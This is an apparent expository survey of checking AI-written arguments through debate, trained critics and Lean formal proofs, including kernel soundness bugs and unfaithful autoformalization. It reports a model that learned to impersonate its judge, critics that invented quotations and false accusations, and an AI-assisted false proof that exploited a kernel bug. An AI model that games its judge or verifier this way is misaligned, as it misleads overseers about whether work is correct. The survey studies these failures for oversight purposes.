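Experiments on debate mostly measure whether a judge picks the right answer, not whether the dispute reveals the flawed step. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite statements about little-known technologies, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. In the control condition, called *consultancy*, a single model argued for one statement and the judge could ask it questions. That statement was false in half the prepared cases.

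| Judge and condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people who read a debate was statistically significant, but some of it may be regression to the mean, since this group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

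Human judges who had read a debate on the statement in question were right in 61% of their judgments overall, but in 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which made up 28% of the total. An overseer could use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts need a second opinion. Among the model judges in the table, debate significantly helped GPT-5.2 and significantly hurt Gemma. The changes for Gemini and Sonnet could be due to chance.

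Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a setup closer to an audit in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge saw the problem and the whole solution. In the control condition, the first model defended its solution without a critic.

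Debate improved the judge's macro-F1, the score that balances misses against false alarms, by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the miss rate on whole solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while the false alarm rate barely changed. The critics in these pairs were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' claims. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the criticism instead.

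Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For a single audit, one independent criticism that the judge then checks may be as good as a debate, and it takes less work.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results, which seem to depend on what the judge can see. Carro and colleagues note that short debates without full access to the relevant text didn't make judges more accurate, but that debate later beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. According to Elasky and colleagues, that advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text too, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from better checking. An overseer with a 300-page analysis is between these two cases, since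 they have the whole text but no time to read it, and may benefit when debaters quote the parts that matter.

### What critics learn from trying to win

Developers can also train models on debates, which may make them better critics or teach them to mislead the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported a gain of four percentage points in judge accuracy.

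In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Flash Lite, which had no access to the correct answers. In the control condition, the model wrote solutions and earned a reward when the judge accepted them. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution.

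Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or another participant, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Avoiding the later decline is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

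The critics also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, they wrote at length and won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with limits and instructions to confirm correct solutions, critics rarely conceded late in training, and they began to quibble over the wording of problems. With an even weaker judge, they invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable, so rebuttals may be more useful in training than in Elasky and colleagues' single judgments.

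Other attempts to strengthen the critic have had limited success. Kenton and colleagues report that Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found, in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising it to win added little. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that solutions became more accurate during training while the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections. An overseer who uses a critic trained to win should therefore expect false alarms. A program can catch the crudest ones by checking that every passage the critic quotes appears in the argument.

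## Checking a formal proof by computer

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every inference in an argument written in a formal language. It applies fixed rules, so a persuasive critic can't mislead it the way one can mislead a judge. It catches invalid inferences far more reliably than any reader or reviewer model, however long the argument is. But it can't check whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means, so someone still has to do that.

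### How Lean works

Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. A Lean file contains definitions, statements of theorems, and proofs. This made-up example has one of each:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_two (n : Nat) (h : IsEven n) : IsEven (n + 2) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨k + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number $n$ as even if $n = 2k$ for some $k$. The next line states the theorem that if $n$ is even, so is $n+2$. The proof starts after the word `by`. It takes the $k$ for which $n = 2k$ and uses $k+1$ for $n+2$, since $n + 2 = 2(k+1)$. The word `omega` calls a program that fills in routine arithmetic.

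Lean turns these instructions into a fully explicit proof and passes it to the *kernel*, a small program that checks each inference. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain that only the kernel has to be trustworthy. If `omega` or the AI that wrote the file makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result. If the author had written `k + 2` in the last line, Lean would have reported an error there.

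Authors can build on a shared library called Mathlib. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

An author can also leave a gap by writing `sorry` in place of a proof. *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction for programmers from overreacted, starts with the theorem that 2 = 2 and puts `sorry` where the proof should go. Lean compiles such a file with only a warning, which is one reason a file can compile without its theorems being proved.

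### Finding a gap by formalising

Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, gives an unusually clear account of how formalisation can locate a bad step. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a long manuscript claiming to prove that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A magic square is a grid in which every row, column and main diagonal has the same sum. A journal reviewer thought the proof was very unlikely to be right, did not look for the error, and suggested formalising the proof in Lean with the help of AI coding agents.

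The argument was an induction on $k$, the number of distinct primes of a certain kind that divide the entries. Lean accepted large parts of it, including the cases up to $k = 2$, but Fukui could not complete the step to larger values. For that step, the manuscript had argued that certain polynomials are not perfect squares, but the proof needed the stronger claim that their values are never square numbers. For example, $t^2 + 1$ isn't the square of another polynomial, but at $t = 0$ it equals 1, which is a square number.

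To continue, Fukui had to write the stronger claim down as a separate hypothesis. Lean then confirmed that the theorem follows if the hypothesis is true. Lean didn't identify the gap the way a referee would, so Fukui still had to find it in the manuscript. But anyone who wants to judge the argument can now start from that hypothesis instead of sixty pages.

A failed formalisation doesn't prove that a step is wrong, as the LeanPRM project found. The formal version may just omit a detail that a mathematician would supply.

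### Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a tempting way to get this wrong in a post on his blog, the Xena Project, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The formal statement is that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$,

$$n \ge 3 \implies a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

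In Lean, the natural numbers include zero. Setting $a = b = c = 0$ and $n = 3$ gives $0 + 0 = 0$, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean only requires a statement to be well formed.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, since no valid proof exists. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof. In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) imagines a library in which `IsPrime` means "prime and greater than 3". One can then prove that every number satisfying `IsPrime` leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who assumes that `IsPrime` has its usual meaning will wrongly conclude that this is true of all primes, including 2 and 3.

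### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

Buzzard's post sets out four questions to ask before believing that Lean has verified a theorem:

1. Does the formal statement match the written one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

For the first question, an auditor has to read the formal statement and every definition it relies on. This is quick for Fermat's Last Theorem, which mentions only whole numbers, addition, powers and equality, but can take weeks for other theorems. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The definitions needed to understand its statement take up about 5,600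 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. That makes sense, because a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false.

The formal theorem may also be a different result from the paper's main theorem. OpenAI's October 2026 release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and Buzzard found that in about 38 cases (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. By this count, about 252 of the 722 manuscripts (35%) have a formal statement of their main result, fewer than the 42% in early reports.

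No program can determine conclusively whether a formal statement matches the informal question it is meant to express. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains that a program would need a formal version of the question to make the comparison. Someone would then have to check that version too, so at some point a person has to judge what the symbols mean.

Compiling is more straightforward, though it can need a large computer. AI-written code could also delete files when compiled, so Buzzard runs it in a *sandbox*, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine.

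The third question is necessary because code elsewhere in a large codebase can make a theorem look stronger than it is. That code might change the meaning of a familiar name or add an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An author who added the desired conclusion as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. A Lean command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard ones, and an unfinished proof adds another to the list. Lean's reference manual classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a program called `comparator`, which checks that the proved theorem matches a separate, trusted copy of the statement.

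*The Footprint Moved* (2026) describes 26 Lean files on Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI agents. The agents put all four questions to the files, and the results differed. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved, and two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Since AI agents also compared the pages with the files, they may have missed other mismatches.

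### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. The release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note instead of a paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered Buzzard's questions one by one in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland (2026) published a log of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

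| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts had already vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it, and Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules without errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs matched it to a copy that relies only on Mathlib, and the proof uses only the three standard axioms |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof |

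The first answer relied on work done long before the proof existed. Fukui reports that an early formal version of the hypothesis depended on the value that Lean assigns to the function at $s = 1$, where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point anyway. When a proof and its formal statement have the same author, nobody may have checked the statement this closely, so an auditor should read it more carefully.

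Sutherland's log also includes results that an auditor could misread as rejections of the proof. Two checkers bundled with the latest Lean release did not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of one of them accepted the whole proof.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

A *soundness bug* lets a proof assistant accept a false theorem. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number $N$ with $3N+1$. The proof assistant Lean accepted the proof, although it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains what went wrong.

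The bug was in how the kernel handles certain definitions that refer to themselves. Suppose someone defines a tree as a number and a list of smaller trees, so that "tree" appears inside another type, "list of trees". To process such a definition, the kernel creates a simpler auxiliary one. If the outer type had a parameter that its contents never used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary definition and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a badly formed expression in that parameter and use it to prove a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the bug could make the kernel accept a proof of anything.

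On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour and soon released corrected versions. An ordinary mistake was very unlikely to trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads normal code catches the bad expression. Exploiting it required a program that sends the definition directly to the kernel. An AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find such an exploit without anyone intending it.

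The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. De Moura traced this to a second, unrelated bug. Nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before the report about Lean's kernel, but Kumar had used an older copy. Lean's release notes (2026) therefore advise anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to update both programs.

Independent checkers still help because a false proof then has to pass two programs instead of one. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) was sceptical, and knew of no case where such a checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes were found in a deliberate search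 for bugs, so Paulson's observation may still be true of published proofs. However, Lean's notes on a later release describe another bug that led both the kernel and nanoda to accept a false proof.

These discoveries may be due more to better attackers than to worse software. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, in its entire release history. AI systems are now very good at finding such bugs.

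Lean's developers have responded by adding checkers that have been proved correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, which Claude wrote under heavy human supervision, together with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so con-leche is not completely independent of that kernel. A bug in the software that compiles con-leche could still cause errors. To reduce that risk, the developers translated con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

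An auditor should run these checkers on an exported copy of the proof instead of trusting the editor's display. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor putting check marks beside a tiny, nonsensical proof. The fault was in a function that handles text, not in the kernel, and the developers have since fixed it. The checks on the Riemann hypothesis avoided this kind of problem by using a copy that contained no executable code.

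### What formal proof costs

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people roughly 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long. Hales, who led the project, compares it with Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude produced in September 2026. The Fermat proof took 11 days and is 13 million lines long.

The number of lines in a proof is a poor measure of how much mathematics it contains. Five days after Alpöge's release, other people had a version that proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 1/150 as many. AI-written proofs are often extremely repetitive, which matters mostly because someone has to store, compile and maintain them.

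Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own computer, and succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Later checks need less memory if someone has already compiled and exported the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory and took just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads.

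Published accounts of these projects mostly give time and hardware, so any dollar figure is a rough estimate. At an assumed $100,000 each, the Kepler project's 20 work-years would cost $2 million. Nanoda's run used about 37 thread-hours, which would cost under $2 at an assumed five cents each. Estimating the cost of Claude's 11 days this way would require knowing how many agents ran at once.

People's time is probably now a large part of an audit's cost. If a specialist needs a minute for each of the 5,600 lines that define the finite simple groups, reading them takes 93 hours, or about $4,700 at $50 an hour. The real cost is probably higher, since a single line can take much longer to understand.

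The work may also need repeating. Guu had to connect two large codebases built on incompatible versions of Lean and Mathlib, which meant first moving one of them to newer versions. After such a change, someone should confirm that the definitions still mean what they did. Guu calls the backlog of unreviewed definitions "semantic debt". In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalising mathematics on a large scale but worry about calls to do it as fast as possible. They think a poorly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

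### Whether a checked proof is enough

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, criticising it, simplifying it and using its ideas elsewhere. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to AI-written proofs. They ask what use a proof is if nobody can read it, even if the formal statement is right and the software has no bugs. In their view, proofs are valuable because people learn techniques from them that they can use on other problems, while a computer's verdict only shows them whether the proof passed the check.

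Hales cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. His experience with the Kepler conjecture explains why. He announced his proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the journal's referees reportedly said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computations. Hales started the formal proof while that review was stalled and more reading was unlikely to settle the question.

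The two sides mostly have different uses of a proof in mind. An overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can learn more from a properly checked formal proof than from a panel of referees. Someone who wants to extend the theorem, or to know why its conditions are necessary, has to understand the argument. Alpöge admitted to not yet having mastered the mathematics around the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the first detailed guide for human readers left 13 hypotheses unproved.

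Formal proof can also help people understand an argument. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help verifying one of his own theorems, which he had lingering doubts about. Lean (2026), a set of slides, reports that the team that helped him verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using the Lean software as a guide. Scholze called the software an assistant for finding a way through the proof's "thick jungle".

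DeMillo and Lipton also argue that formal checking only moves the need for trust. The overseer has to trust the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. This is true, and the July bug shows that it matters. But once developers fix a kernel, anyone can recheck old proofs with it. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, whereas nobody can ask thousands of former referees to reread the papers they reviewed.

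Some of their evidence is weaker. They attribute nanoda's failure on the Collatz proof to blind spots it shared with Lean, but the postmortem found two unrelated bugs. They also cite OpenAI's three withdrawn papers as a sign that the automated process is fragile. According to Buzzard, none of the three had Lean code, so the withdrawals are, if anything, a reason to formalise more.

A milder objection, which is harder to answer, is that believing a result because Lean has verified it is an appeal to authority. Benjamin Friedman takes this view in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), although he does believe such results. He would say he *knows* a theorem only after studying the proof and convincing himself. Few overseers can meet that standard for any long argument, with or without Lean.

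### Arguments that Lean cannot check yet

Some mathematics is hard to formalise because nobody has written the necessary definitions. In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Auguste Poiroux of the start-up Math, Inc. says that the building blocks are missing for many areas. AI systems are quickly filling these gaps, and have since formalised the classification of finite simple groups and the Stacks Project, a large reference work on algebraic geometry. People still have to review the new definitions.

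Formal checking has a more basic limit when an argument is about the world. In the case for the reservoir, Lean could check the arithmetic behind the estimate that the wells will last ten years, but not whether the water table will keep falling at last year's rate. Formalising the argument would at least force its author to state that assumption, as an argument map does. Fukui makes a similar point about medicine and the social sciences, where a computer can rerun an analysis but can't determine whether a measurement captured what it was supposed to.

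Arguments that weigh several partial reasons are also difficult to check formally. Lean can verify a probability calculation, but someone has to choose the probabilities. In a typical policy analysis, the serious disagreements are probably about those choices.

Software is the main exception outside mathematics, because a program is already written in a formal language. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. A proof still covers only the properties someone wrote down, and it describes the code, not the physical machine that runs it.

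## Whether the formal proof matches the written argument

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem is true, but the written proof published with it can still contain an error, because the two proofs may use different reasoning. This matters to an auditor looking for bad steps and to anyone who plans to use an intermediate result from the written proof. A *faithful translation* is a formal version that states the same claims as the text and uses the same reasoning. *Autoformalization*, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language, often produces a version that is not faithful.

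### A wrong proof and a correct translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a small example. The theorem is that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The written proof takes $-1$ as a double root and $1$ as a single root, factorises $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and concludes that $p(x) \ge 0$ because neither factor is negative.

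The written factorisation, $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, has the multiplicities swapped. It should be $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, which is non-negative when $x \ge -1$. At $x = 0$, the written factorisation gives $-1$, but $p(0) = 1$. Even if the written factorisation were correct, it would not show that $p$ is non-negative for all $x \ge -1$, because $x - 1$ is negative whenever $x < 1$.

Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model worked out the correct multiplicities and returned a valid proof. An auditor who knew only that the code compiled might have concluded that the written proof was sound.

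The model also changed a correct proof. The theorem was that if $A$ is a symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of $A^2$ sum to at least zero. The written proof begins by changing to a basis in which $A$ is diagonal. The Lean version skips this and uses the symmetry of $A$ directly, which turns the sum into a sum of squares.

The usual procedure naturally leads to such changes. A model drafts a Lean proof using the text as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. No part of this loop compares the result with the text. If a written step is false, a faithful version of it can't compile, so the model can finish only by departing from the text.

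Some researchers use measures of translation that don't detect this. In *ProofBridge*, Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025) translate theorems together with their proofs, but they count a translation as semantically correct if the formal theorem is equivalent to the written one. By that measure, the translation of the cubic proof succeeds. They also mention that the mathematician Terence Tao found a non-trivial bug in his own 2023 paper while formalising it, so formalisation can expose errors when the person doing it follows the text.

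### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It posted a Lean proof together with the written one (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). Bastounis and colleagues describe two places where the proofs differ.

The first is a bound in a lemma about solving $N\varphi = F$, where $N$ is a derivative in a fixed direction and $F$ is a smooth function on a two-dimensional torus (a square with its opposite edges joined). The lemma bounds the size of $\varphi$ and its derivatives up to order $m$. The paper's bound uses the derivatives of $F$ up to order $m+4$, while the Lean version uses them up to order $m+5$.

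The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. Both split $F$ into waves, each with a frequency $k$. Solving the equation divides each wave by a number that may be as small as about $1/(1+|k|)$, which costs one power of $1+|k|$. Taking $m$ derivatives costs another $m$ powers, and controlling $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ gains back $m+4$. Each wave therefore contributes at most a constant times

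$$(1+|k|)^{m+1-(m+4)} = (1+|k|)^{-3}.$$

In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite for any exponent below $-2$, so this is enough. The Lean proof uses a series with exponent $-4$, so it needs one more derivative.

The paper's calculation is easy to check by hand and seems to work, so this mismatch isn't a sign of an error. But the Lean proof that OpenAI published with the paper establishes only the weaker bound, so a mathematician who wants to use the stronger one has to rely on the written proof.

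The second difference is in an argument that two solutions of the same equations must be identical. Both versions bound an integral involving the pressure in a region of size $R$. The paper's bound depends only on $B_R$, which measures the difference between the two velocities in that region. The Lean bound also depends on $A_R$, which measures how quickly that difference varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

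The proofs of this bound also differ. The paper cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operators but requires an extra derivative, which is where $A_R$ comes from. This may be because an author can cite a theorem from a book, but a Lean proof can use it only if it is already in a library or someone proves it from scratch.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Their term "mistranslation" is a little harsh, because OpenAI describes its code as a formalisation of the paper's results, and code can formalise results without following the paper's proofs. Still, a reader could easily assume that the code checks every lemma in the paper. (Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, in Scientific American, covers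 a separate dispute about whether the result qualifies for a million-dollar prize only through a loophole.)

Bastounis and colleagues found it very time-consuming to compare the proofs by hand. GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch after just over three minutes, but their prompts named the lemma or bound and stated a concern that the translation wasn't faithful, so this doesn't show how well the model would do without a hint. A list of such differences would help an auditor decide where to start reading, because a model that can't prove a written step has to find a way around it, and the Lean proof then departs from the text. Both of these mismatches may have an innocent explanation, though.

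### Editing a proof to see whether the translation follows

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) measured how often translators undo a change to the text. They started with 744 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, and made 2,637 edits, each in one place in a theorem or its written proof. Some edits changed a number or reversed a symbol, for example from $\le$ to $\ge$. Others deleted the justification for a step but kept its result.

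Seven systems translated the edited texts into Lean. Another model then judged whether each translation followed the edit or restored the original. After a deletion, a translation counted as following the edit only if it left the unjustified claim unproved. In one case, the edit changed $2^2$ to $5^2$ in a step that rewrote 4 as $2^2$, and ProofBridge's Lean code restored $2^2$.

The table shows how often translations followed edits to the proof. The ranges cover two collections of problems, and the percentages leave out translations that the judge could not classify.

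| Translator | Number or symbol changed | Justification deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Four models trained to prove Lean theorems | 3–10% | 19–60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4–8% | 21–37% |
| ProofBridge | 39–45% | 14–28% |
| ProofFlow | 20–33% | 29–33% |

The 60% is misleading. It comes from the smallest model, and about two-thirds of that model's supposedly faithful translations contained no proof. Excluding those, no model kept more than 40% of the deletions. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, the two systems built for translating proofs, did better on numbers and symbols but still restored the original more than half the time.

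When the translation restores the original number, Lean can't detect the wrong number in the text. By these figures, an auditor who used Gemini 3.1 Pro in this way would miss over 90% of such changes. The systems followed edits to the theorem more often than edits to the proof. On one collection, ProofBridge followed about 80% of the number and symbol edits to theorems, while Gemini followed 23%. In the other cases Gemini mostly restored the original theorem, which is another reason to read the formal statement before trusting a proof of it.

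These results probably understate what models can do. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which conflicts with copying a false step. Gui and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for preserving errors, in prompts or training, might help. Much stronger models have also appeared since, but GPT-6 Astra behaved the same way on the cubic proof when asked for code that compiles. An auditor should at least tell the translator to keep every error and to mark any step it can't prove.

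Paraphrasing the theorems and proofs without changing their meaning also affected the results. On one collection, it raised the share of fully correct translations by DeepSeek-Prover, one of the four theorem-proving models, from 1.2% to as much as 12.7%. A translation may therefore fail more because of how the author phrased the proof than because of its mathematics.

### What undecidability rules out

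Bastounis and colleagues also argue that a perfect translator is impossible. They imagine a textbook author who has a list of polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ with integer coefficients. The author picks one, $p_e$, and defines $n_e$ as the smallest natural number $n$ for which the equation

$$p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. The author then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e+1)$ and remarks that $(r_e+1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.

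The algebra is trivial, but $n_e$ may not exist. If the equation has a solution for every $n$, then $r_e$ isn't a number, and on their view no faithful translation is possible. They prove that if $k$ is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every $e$ whether $n_e$ exists, not even one that could tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. They also construct harder versions of the problem, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

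A simple example shows how Lean could hide the problem. Suppose $p_e = x_1 + x_2 - n$. For every $n$, the equation $p_e = 0$ has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$, so $n_e$ does not exist. But a standard Lean function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives $n_e = 0$ and $r_e = 1$, and Lean accepts the author's remark because it now reduces to $4 = 4$.

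The theorem rules out only a translator that always gives an answer and is never wrong on an infinite family of texts. It doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate. Similarly, no algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers, yet AI systems now prove very difficult theorems.

A translator can also report that the answer is unknown, or record the existence of $n_e$ as an unproved assumption. The second option seems more faithful, because the author never proved that $n_e$ exists either. The Navier–Stokes mismatches don't involve undecidability. One would expect them from a procedure that accepts any proof that compiles, and developers can change that procedure.

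Lean can assign a default value to something that doesn't exist. When a text defines something as the smallest, the largest or the limit, an auditor should therefore check that the Lean version proves it exists. Lean also gives the Riemann zeta function a default value at $s = 1$, where the function is undefined.

### Translating one step at a time

A model has less freedom to change an argument if it has to translate each step separately. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model translates one sentence at a time, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks each sentence together with the ones before it. If a sentence fails, the user can retry or rewrite it without losing the earlier work, or put it on hold and continue as if it were true. At the end, the system checks whether the steps together prove the theorem. In an audit, the steps on hold would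 be the ones that still need checking.

The reported success rates are low. On grade-school problems with correct solutions, the system fully verified 6.1% of solutions at the first attempt, compared with 5.3% when the model translated the whole solution at once. With up to ten retries for each failed step, it verified 27.9%. If a failure to verify is treated as a sign of an error, the other 72% are false alarms. But the model was small and dates from 2024, and Isabelle had only its basic library, so a current system should do much better.

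Some failures came from the way people write. One solution contained the sentence "Make sure you see why this is the case", which isn't a claim, and it gave the reason for a step after the step. When Hu and colleagues removed or reordered such sentences in 100 solutions to number theory problems, the share that the system verified completely rose from 6% to 12%. An auditor could tidy a text in the same way, but should keep a record of the changes, since tidying can also remove an error.

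Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *LeanTutor*, use Lean to check students' proofs in basic arithmetic. Their system translates each proof into Lean one step at a time and stops at the first compiler error, which it reports as the student's first error. They acknowledge that the error may instead come from the translation.

They tested it with GPT-4o mini, another small model from 2024, and gave the model a reference solution to each problem. The system translated every step correctly in 18% of 150 correct proofs. The team also made 146 incorrect proofs by deleting a step near the end. In 30% of these, the system translated everything before the gap correctly and then produced an error at the gap. Translating the whole proof at once did this in 22% of cases, though the difference could be due to chance. On the correct proofs, translating the whole proof at once did better than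 the system, at 27%.

Giving the model the reference solution made its translations more accurate overall, but also led it to depart from the student's argument. In 51% of its wrong translations, the model had copied a line from the reference. An auditor who has a known proof of the same theorem should probably leave it out of the translator's prompt.

### LeanSide's record on 137 student proofs

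*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence about stepwise translation, because experts reviewed every translated step. The system first splits a student's proof into small claims and writes each one as a Lean statement without a proof. A model tries to prove the statements only after this step, so the translation is less likely to drift towards whatever is easy to prove. Another model translates the Lean statements back into English without seeing the student's text, so that the student can compare this English version with the original.

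The study took place in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course. In 23 sessions, students submitted 137 proofs, including revisions. The experts judged that 56 were fully correct, 57 had at least one wrong step, and 24 were incomplete but had no wrong steps.

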